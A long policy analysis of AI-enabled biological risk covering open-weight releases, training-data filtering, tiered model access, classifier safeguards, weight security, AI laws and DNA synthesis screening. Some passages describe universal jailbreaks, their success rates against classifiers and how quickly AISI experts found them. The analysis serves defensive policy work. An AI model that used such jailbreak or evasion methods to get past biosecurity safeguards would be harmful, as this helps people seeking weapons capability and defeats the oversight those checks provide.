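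Competition matters partly because many of the warnings about AI and biology come from companies that would gain from restrictions on open models. In June 2026, according to Axios, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and senior AI executives at Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter about the risk of AI-derived bioweapons. All of these companies sell access to closed models. Their commercial interest doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence before banning the free open models that compete with theirs.

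The main objection is that small increases in risk accumulate. Each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes the same comparison. Suppose each release raises the annual risk by a tenth of its current level, an increase few people would notice. After 17 releases, a risk of 0.3% would have grown to about 1.5%.

Open models have improved in this way on Epoch AI's index. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored 142.2, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Several models came out in between, and none raised the best open score by more than about four points. The margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, so each developer could have claimed that its model was not clearly better than the last. Yet the total rise of more than nine points is larger than the current gap between open and closed models.

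Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering the absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases that each add little risk doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. But they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are public. That could also be a reason to give absolute risk more weight, since a mistake about it would be permanent.

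Supporters of openness can reply that a single developer can't stop the accumulation. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 and the other Chinese models would still have been available. gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below R1. Withholding it would have kept a useful model from researchers while doing very little to limit attackers. Higher test scores also don't necessarily mean higher risk, as Active Site's trial showed.

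This reply is persuasive about gpt-oss but weaker as a general policy, because if every developer justifies its release by pointing to the others, no developer ever has a reason to stop. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a level of biological ability above which they wouldn't publish weights, whatever their competitors had already released. The limit would have to bind Chinese developers as well as American ones, and it would have to be in place before anyone crossed it. Once one developer published weights above the limit, the marginal-risk argument would again be correct for every developer after it.

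### How much a four-month delay could help

If governments and companies restrict only the leading closed models, the restrictions lose much of their effect once open models catch up. The following estimate of what they achieve in the meantime is original arithmetic, not a published result. It starts from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which model restrictions and synthesis screening together reduced the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% a year. If open models catch up after four months, and the whole benefit then disappears, the policy averts

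(1.25% − 0.4%) × 4/12 ≈ 0.28 percentage points

for each step in capability. The reduction happens only once, because the risk returns to 1.25% a year when an open model reaches the same level. It is still worth having. For an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, a reduction of 0.28 percentage points saves at least 280 lives in expectation.

A "step" here means the survey's whole advance to AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If that advance came in five smaller steps, each delayed by four months, each delay would avert about a fifth as much. Counting every new model as a separate 0.28-point step would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit.

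If the survey's figures and the four-month lag are right, 0.28 points is an upper limit even for the whole advance. The main reason is that the 0.85 points include the effect of screening, which would continue after open models caught up. The survey doesn't separate the effects of the two precautions, but if each cuts the total risk by the same proportion (about 43%), restricting models for four months would avert about 0.18 points without screening and 0.10 with it.

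Delays also work badly against patient attackers. Someone who can't get help from a closed model in March can use an open one in July, and if all potential attackers waited, the policy would postpone attacks without preventing any. During the delay, they could also get some of the same help from slightly older open models. The experts also assumed there would be safeguards against jailbreaking. If some users get past them, the protection is incomplete from the first day.

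| Assumption | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Four-month delay, all protection then ends | 0.28 points |
| Eight-month delay, all protection then ends | 0.57 points |
| Four-month delay from model restrictions alone, no screening | 0.18 points |
| Four-month delay from model restrictions alone, screening already in place | 0.10 points |
| Restrictions also cover open models, with screening, for five years | 4.1 points |

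In the last row, the rules also cover open models, so the protection would last for as long as developers complied. The chance of a large human-caused epidemic over five years would fall from about 6.1% to 2.0%. A policy that exempts open models meets the survey's condition of closed weights only until those models catch up.

Timing is crucial for such a rule because nobody can recall weights that have already been released. If open models reached the dangerous level four months after closed models did, and the rule took effect a month later, it would be too late to keep that level of capability out of open models and could only prevent the release of more dangerous ones.

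A delay averts a larger share of the extra risk if defences are improving. Suppose that better vaccines, disease surveillance and screening steadily reduced the extra annual risk from 0.85 points to zero over one year. Without a delay, the extra risk over that year would total about 0.43 points. A four-month delay would avert 0.24 of them, more than half, because it covers the period when defences are weakest. This is slightly less than the 0.28 points averted if defences don't improve, but much less risk remains after the delay.

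The delay could also help create those defences, for instance if developers gave vaccine researchers early access to their best models. If four months of such work permanently removed a tenth of the extra risk, it would avert another 0.085 points a year, or about 0.43 points over five years. That is more than the delay achieves directly, so 0.28 would no longer be an upper limit. But the benefit depends on defenders using the time, and four months is short for anything that requires clinical trials or new legislation.

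### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Rules could cover open models without banning them if developers could publish models that had never learned the dangerous parts of biology. Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. A model that never had that knowledge would have to learn it before it could help someone engineer a pandemic.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material about dual-use biology filtered out. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

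The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects but knew much less about the biology the researchers had tried to remove. On one version of the test, they did no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text to test whether they would regain the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this retraining over ten times better than models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Harmless retraining on unrelated text quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards but did not weaken the protection from filtering.

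However, a filtered model can still answer questions about the missing information if someone gives it a document that contains it. Many AI systems can now search the web, so a model may not need to remember a fact to use it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document may not need the model. That is true when the answer is a single fact, but less true when the difficulty lies in combining many documents or applying them to a failed experiment. A different safeguard made the models worse at using such documents, but no combination of safeguards that the researchers tried withstood every attack.

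The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a company could filter the model for everyone and give vetted scientists a separate database with the missing information. With an open model, nobody can control which documents a user supplies.

The experiment was also small. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive. A much larger model might work out some of the missing biology from the remaining training data. The retraining was modest compared with what the attacker imagined in OpenAI's study could do. The tests covered factual knowledge, so they can't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to someone in a laboratory.

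Even measuring the knowledge was difficult. The main test had four options per question, but on its original version a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers had to remove questions that models could guess. They also trained models on false information about dangerous biology to strengthen the safeguard, but this often raised the scores of filtered models. They suspect that the false texts made the models better at guessing.

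OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, with less success. It filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biological datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way, but the two scored about the same. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because half of a large dataset may still contain most of the important facts, often more than once. Together, the results suggest that filtering has to be nearly complete to work, which makes it harder to keep ordinary biology in the data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and a model meant for biologists would probably lose useful knowledge if filtered this way.

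Some developers also filter the training data of specialised biological models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents may help people undo the safeguards on these models when their weights are public. A specialised model that was reasonably safe when published could therefore become more dangerous as general-purpose models improve, and its developer could not update the copies people had already downloaded.

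## Restricting access to the strongest models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can change the safeguards after release and give some customers more access than others. Anthropic does both, and offers its strongest model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for vetted organisations. How much these restrictions reduce the risk of a pandemic depends on how many dangerous users they stop and how many of those users find help elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either.

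### From a request to an answer

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It works against blunt questions, but jailbreaks can bypass it.

Anthropic added several outer layers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The most important are classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff sorted possible uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to weapons, then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

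The classifiers mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, which are methods of asking that reliably get past the safeguards on almost any question. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that AI would mostly help with long processes that need repeated advice, so a single answer would help an attacker little. Anthropic acknowledges that ASL-3 does not aim to stop other jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks also make the model much less competent, so an attacker gains little from using them.

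An attacker's need for repeated help also makes monitoring more effective. Slower, more accurate programs examine conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer but possibly in time to close an account. Suppose they detect only 2% of harmful exchanges. An attacker would have a 90% chance of escaping detection after five such exchanges, but only a 13% chance after 100. This calculation assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which overstates how well monitoring works, because a disguise that works once will probably work again.

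Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. When the company learns of one, it can use a language model to write many similar examples and retrain its classifiers on them. It aims to do this within days or weeks, so a jailbreak that an attacker finds in the first month of a project may no longer work by the third month.

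None of these layers can establish who is asking, which matters a great deal in biology. Researchers developing a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. ASL-3 therefore allowed exemptions from some classifiers for organisations Anthropic already dealt with. Anthropic checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had complied with its usage policy. It kept monitoring exempted users and could switch the classifiers back on.

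### One model in two versions

By 2026, Anthropic was blocking much more. It released Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users who asked a blocked question got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said that the safeguards, which also covered subjects such as cybersecurity, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The burden fell unevenly, since a biologist might have triggered them all day. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

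In August Anthropic retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results for patients, help doctors with clinical tasks and teach biology. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

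| Date | Anyone | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, with a narrow range of weapons information blocked | Exemptions from some classifiers |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology sent to a weaker model | Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with dual-use biology sent to a weaker model | Claude Mythos 5, for a small group |
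| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1, through trusted access programmes |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2, for cyberdefenders and life scientists who pass vetting |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. By late November, life scientists could apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

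Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the current terms of access. Customers must pass vetting and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would keep the data on customers' own systems and monitor it there automatically. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting limits access far more than cost does.

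In Anthropic's tests, the public version, Fable 5.2, did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on a set of scientific research tasks, scoring 74.6% against 75.3%. A virologist using the public version would presumably lose far more than this gap suggests, because the tasks also cover subjects that Anthropic doesn't block. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Protein design is mostly harmless, but the small difference suggests that restricting only the very best model would achieve little. Anthropic also applies safeguards to its Opus models.

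### OpenAI's programme and specialised biological models

OpenAI also has a less restricted service for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. In July 2026, the company described it as being for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI considers an institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls. It admits that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing useful work.

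The two companies' programmes look similar, and both depend mostly on institutions. That makes sense if a university or drug company already supervises its staff and has a reputation to lose. It works less well when the institution has a military programme, or when an employee misuses a legitimate account. The terms published on these pages don't give the share of applicants each company rejects or the number of users it has later removed.

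Managed access is harder to arrange for specialised biological models. University groups often build them and publish the weights, and few of these groups could run an office to vet users. Bettelheim and Owens report a complaint from researchers at six universities that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments. A filter also has less information for judging a request, because a sequence doesn't come with an explanation of what the user wants it for.

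Developers could restrict the finished model, its most sensitive functions or the data needed to train it. Google DeepMind took the first approach with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It offered the model through a website and, from November 2024, gave the weights to academics who applied for them. The terms mainly prevented commercial use, but the release showed that a developer can let scientists use a model without publishing its weights. This arrangement relies on trusting every recipient, because anyone who receives the weights can copy them.

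Restricting data could be more durable, at least for data that nobody has published yet. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to restrict some new virus data. Scientists with a good reason could analyse the data on secure computers without downloading it. A developer without access would have to repeat the experiments, which costs far more than retraining a model. But a single laboratory or journal can undo the restriction by publishing such data openly.

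### How well safeguards hold

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports an early test of the company's classifiers against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a version of Claude. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required nearly a quarter more computation.

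Attackers can try repeatedly, so a failure rate of 4.4% per attempt doesn't mean that the classifiers stop 95.6% of attackers. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have an 89% chance of getting past the classifiers at least once. A long project would need more than one success, so the universal jailbreak is the more relevant test. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it acknowledged that later testing had also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and said that it had found remedies for them.

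AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. In December 2025 it reported that this had taken about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It had still succeeded with every system it tested. Seven hours is very little time for a group that plans to spend a year on a weapon, although it is a long time for a curious user. Most lone attackers are less skilled than AISI's experts and would need much longer or would give up.

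The 85% improvement in Fable 5 covers only one kind of error. It is the drop in questions sent to the weaker model, and switching the classifier off would have produced a 100% drop. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include the rate at which it caught them. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from a more lenient classifier.

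Because misuse is rare, false alarms are hard to avoid even with an excellent classifier. Suppose that one biology user in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of dangerous users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people and probably the one dangerous person. A developer can't investigate all of them closely, so information about users' identities and affiliations is valuable.

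### What restriction does to an estimate

In Righetti's AI scenario, where every potential attacker gets full help, AI adds 0.98 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic (1.14% instead of 0.16%). With restricted access, the probability becomes

0.16% + 0.98% × (g + (1 − g) × t × v).

Here g is the share of dangerous users who still get full help from the best model, t is the share of the rest who turn to a different model, and v is the share of the best model's help that the different model provides.

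Several kinds of protection reduce g. If identity checks and monitoring deter 10% of dangerous users from trying, filters stop 70% of those who try, and the developer detects 20% of the rest before they have learned enough, then g is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 21.6%. If 75% of the people who don't get full help use another model that gives them half as much help, the total is 0.66% a year. No experiment supports these inputs, so the result illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

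| Assumptions | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1.14% |
| Restrictions as described above | 0.66% |
| Filters stop 90% instead of 70% | 0.57% |
| Developer detects 60% in time instead of 20% | 0.59% |
| Other model is as helpful as the best one | 0.95% |
| Other model gives a tenth as much help | 0.43% |
| Nobody turns to another model | 0.37% |

In this example, the quality of the alternatives matters more than further improvements to the filters. Even if no dangerous user got any help from the best model, the probability would fall only to 0.53%, because so many would get some help elsewhere. One developer's restrictions therefore reduce the probability much more if its competitors have similar ones.

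Anthropic claimed in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that were not available elsewhere. If so, v was well below 1 at the time, at least for some tasks. v will rise as open-weight models catch up. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, the platform sent some requests to other companies' models instead, which is some evidence that t is high.

The calculation treats all dangerous users alike, which probably makes restrictions look too effective. Suppose that a tenth of attackers are skilled enough to get past any safeguard, and that each of them is five times as likely as the others to cause an epidemic. A system that stopped everyone else would stop 90% of attackers but leave 36% of the added risk. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a detected user is free to try another model, which might not be true of someone whom a developer reports to the police.

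Restrictions could also fail through vetted users. Righetti's model suggests that this risk is small as long as the group is small. Suppose 10,000 biologists with doctorates get a model that doubles their chance of making a virus from 20% to 40%, and that vetting fails to exclude anyone with bad intentions. At his central values, the annual probability of an epidemic rises by

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 0.2 ≈ 0.008 percentage points.

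Giving the model to all 150,000 such people would add about 0.12 points. These figures leave out accidents, stolen accounts and state programmes, all of which could matter more than a malicious individual who passes the checks.

Model restrictions don't have to work perfectly if there are other defences. Steph Guerra's team at RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence because people may be able to get around any one of them. The team groups the dangers into help with acquiring biological weapons, help with evading controls on materials, and the design of weapons not found in nature. A developer's filters can reduce all three, but only for people who use that developer's models.

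### Blocked research

The best argument against strict filters is that biology is also where advanced AI might save the most lives. Harmless and dangerous work can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to collapse. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins would have obstructed that work.

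In the example above, restrictions lower the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.48 percentage points. At Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that saves about 12,000 lives a year in expectation. About 60 million people die every year from all causes, so if restrictions slowed medical progress enough to raise that number by one in 5,000, the additional deaths would roughly equal the lives saved.

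Such a slowdown is conceivable if researchers lose access for years, but much less likely if they are vetted within weeks and the public version answers ordinary health questions. By the same method, giving 10,000 biologists full access would cause about 200 expected deaths a year, which the benefits of their work could plausibly outweigh. The case for blocking the general public is therefore much stronger than the case for making professional biologists wait.

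Vetting can still favour people who are already established. Anthropic offers scientists a discounted team plan, but only principal investigators or their equivalents at academic or non-profit institutions can apply. This requirement applies to the discount, not to Mythos access, but a vetting programme that relied on similar evidence would exclude independent researchers and many small companies.

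### Who decides, and for which countries

Andersen's worry that companies could decide which research goes ahead is somewhat overstated, since a company can withhold only its own model. But if researchers come to need the best models to compete, losing access could be nearly as serious as losing a grant.

Wain-Hobson replies that scientists have not shown that they would decide better. He points to the many academics who supported experiments on influenza viruses that he considers reckless. He also doubts that they could agree in time, because their opinions vary so widely. This is a reasonable criticism of leaving the decision to virologists, but it doesn't follow that companies should decide. His own example of a refusal that worked came from a public body, the US defence research agency DARPA, which turned down a proposal for coronavirus research on safety grounds.

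Anthropic also has a stake in biology, the field in which it controls access to Mythos. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has built a wet lab and wants to find treatments for rare diseases, though a spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused access to a competitor, but a drug company that applies for Mythos has to describe its work to a possible rival. Letting applicants appeal to an independent body would reduce this problem. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues for government review of the most powerful models. Such review currently relies on voluntary consultation.

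Government involvement also makes access unequal between countries. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and after the government lifted them, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations. The controls also affected the public version, Fable 5. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, describes the company as preparing to restore worldwide access to it. A vaccine laboratory in another country could therefore lose a tool because of a decision in Washington that it had no say in.

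Supporters of excluding whole countries can argue that some governments run weapons programmes, and that a developer can't inspect a laboratory in a hostile country. These are better reasons for extra checks on institutions with military links than for excluding everyone in a country. Broad exclusions also make a hidden location a less useful warning sign, because ordinary researchers have to hide theirs to get access.

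### Theft of the weights

These controls do not restrict anyone who steals the model's weights. A thief could use the model as freely as an open-weight one, perhaps before defenders knew it had leaked.

ASL-3 therefore included security measures alongside the classifiers. Anthropic requires two people to authorise certain actions, controls what software runs on staff computers and limits how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit works because model weights are large files. A thief who could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model.

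The ASL-3 security standard mainly protects against criminals and other non-state attackers. In the month it activated the standard, Anthropic narrowed the scope to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Both halves of ASL-3 therefore hinder a capable government least, since it can also evade location checks. Theft would help lone actors mostly if the thief published or sold the weights.

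### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. It applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that requires signatories to assess risks including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If the developer doesn't comply, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

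California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, so the law partly adopts the marginal-risk argument made for open models.

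New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Wain-Hobson's essay, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably deter companies more than the fine would.

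None of the three laws sets a level of biological ability above which a developer must restrict a model. None requires developers to check users' identities or prohibits them from publishing a model's weights. In California, a company can raise its own threshold for stronger safeguards if it publishes the change and its reasons. The European rules are stricter because a regulator can decide that a developer's measures are inadequate, although the developer still proposes them.

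The laws also barely cover specialised biological models. Most take far less computing power to train than the American thresholds, and a model that only produces genetic sequences is hard to describe as general-purpose under the European rules. A university that builds one can therefore usually publish the weights without having to assess or report the biological risk under any of these laws.

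## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can only supply information. Someone who follows its advice may still need biological material, which scientists often get by ordering custom DNA from a company. How much AI adds to the risk therefore depends partly on how carefully these companies check their orders. Righetti's calculation includes such controls in the chance of succeeding outside a laboratory, which he keeps the same with and without AI. Active Site's trial gave participants their materials, so they did not face this obstacle.

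Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. The US health department also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such material changes hands, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

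A DNA company is in some ways better placed to spot misuse than an AI developer. It has the exact sequence, a delivery address and usually the name of an institution, while the developer may have only a question that a student could also ask.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when researchers made a virus by chemical synthesis, and to software that private organisations developed for DNA companies a few years later. Many large suppliers now follow a common protocol. Gammack, who heads a company that follows it, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip the checks may win orders that careful companies delay or refuse.

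### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Benchtop synthesisers are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

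To be certified, a supplier must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with simulated attacks.

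The policy replaces a 2024 framework that already required recipients of federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A Chinese account of a report in the journal *Science*, 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, nevertheless presents the new policy as the first compulsory rule of its kind. The larger change is in how the government will enforce the rule.

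| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests suppliers and screening systems |
| Benchtop machines | Rules cover their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Operators of screening systems also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

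Institutions have good reason to comply. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for further funding. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027. That is just before 2028, the year respondents were asked about in both large surveys of biological risk, and about 16 months after the release of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that may be roughly as capable in biology as the models OpenAI treats as High.

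The main limit of NSTM-6 is that it binds only people and organisations that take federal research money, not privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders but, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, has no means of enforcing this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers might screen everyone because one system is simpler to run, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

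People without doctorates in wet-lab biology account for about four fifths of the risk in Righetti's AI scenario, and few of them are likely to buy DNA with a federal grant. NSTM-6 will therefore affect them mainly through suppliers that decide to screen everybody. The policy is also much narrower than the mandatory screening across major economies that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine, so the lower risk they forecast for that scenario can't be attributed to NSTM-6.

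### The open letter and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June and lists biologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. Two think tanks organised it, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the non-partisan Institute for Progress. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the letter also asked Congress to make suppliers keep records of orders and of exactly what they sold, to help investigators after an incident.

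A letter signed by AI companies and DNA makers called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, and urged Congress to act in its current session. The AI companies had little to lose by signing, because almost all the cost of screening falls on another industry. The signatures of DNA makers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies are more informative, since these companies would have to comply. They also have a commercial interest in a universal rule, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that don't screen. That interest explains why an industry would ask for regulation, but it is no reason to oppose the rule.

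U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January. It would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers, whoever the buyer is. Suppliers would also undergo audits and could face fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. A bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

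Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce the merged text as a new bill. The Initiative wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. Even if Congress passed the law in spring 2027, those rules might not appear until spring 2028.

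The House has also considered a more modest measure, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), which would amend a research law to support screening. California's legislature has a bill with requirements similar to those of S. 3741, but Gammack prefers a national law because rules that differ from state to state would be hard to administer.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

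### Criticisms and replies

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed NSTM-6, but they see several gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. A more optimistic view from Johns Hopkins is that if foreign companies have to screen orders to sell to American customers, many may adopt the same standard everywhere without a treaty. This would work better under S. 3741, because a foreign supplier can ignore NSTM-6 if it doesn't want business from federally funded laboratories.

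Partial coverage protects less than it appears to, because attackers don't choose suppliers at random. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. If attackers had to guess, and nine in ten of the suppliers that screen recognised a dangerous order, screening would catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of first orders. Reporting flagged orders makes screening more useful, because it could lead the police to the buyer before they try again.

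Another weakness is that the requirements apply only to new benchtop machines, and Gronvall worries about the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. Monrad and colleagues consider the security of these machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

AI may also make the checks less reliable. Comparing an order with a list of known threats works best when the threat resembles something on the list, and Gammack warns that AI is producing sequences less obviously related to anything in nature. Suppliers could instead judge a sequence by what it would do. The US government had planned to move to such a standard on 13 October 2026, but Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared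 less than two weeks before that date. Predicting what a sequence would do is difficult, and a supplier that predicts badly will either miss threats or delay a lot of harmless research.

One reply to this criticism is that screening systems can improve as well, and Monrad and colleagues are supporting new algorithms designed to cope with AI-enabled evasion. Another is that attackers can't test whether a novel virus would spread between people, so a lone actor would probably have more confidence in a known one, which existing systems are better at recognising. The criticism therefore applies more to well-resourced groups than to the novices in most uplift experiments. But Monrad and colleagues admit that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

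Enforcement depends on money that the government has not promised. NIST has to write standards, verify screening systems and test suppliers in less than a year, but the policy makes these duties subject to available funding. Drew Endy, the Stanford synthetic biologist, praised the move to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers. A future president could revise the policy because it isn't a law.

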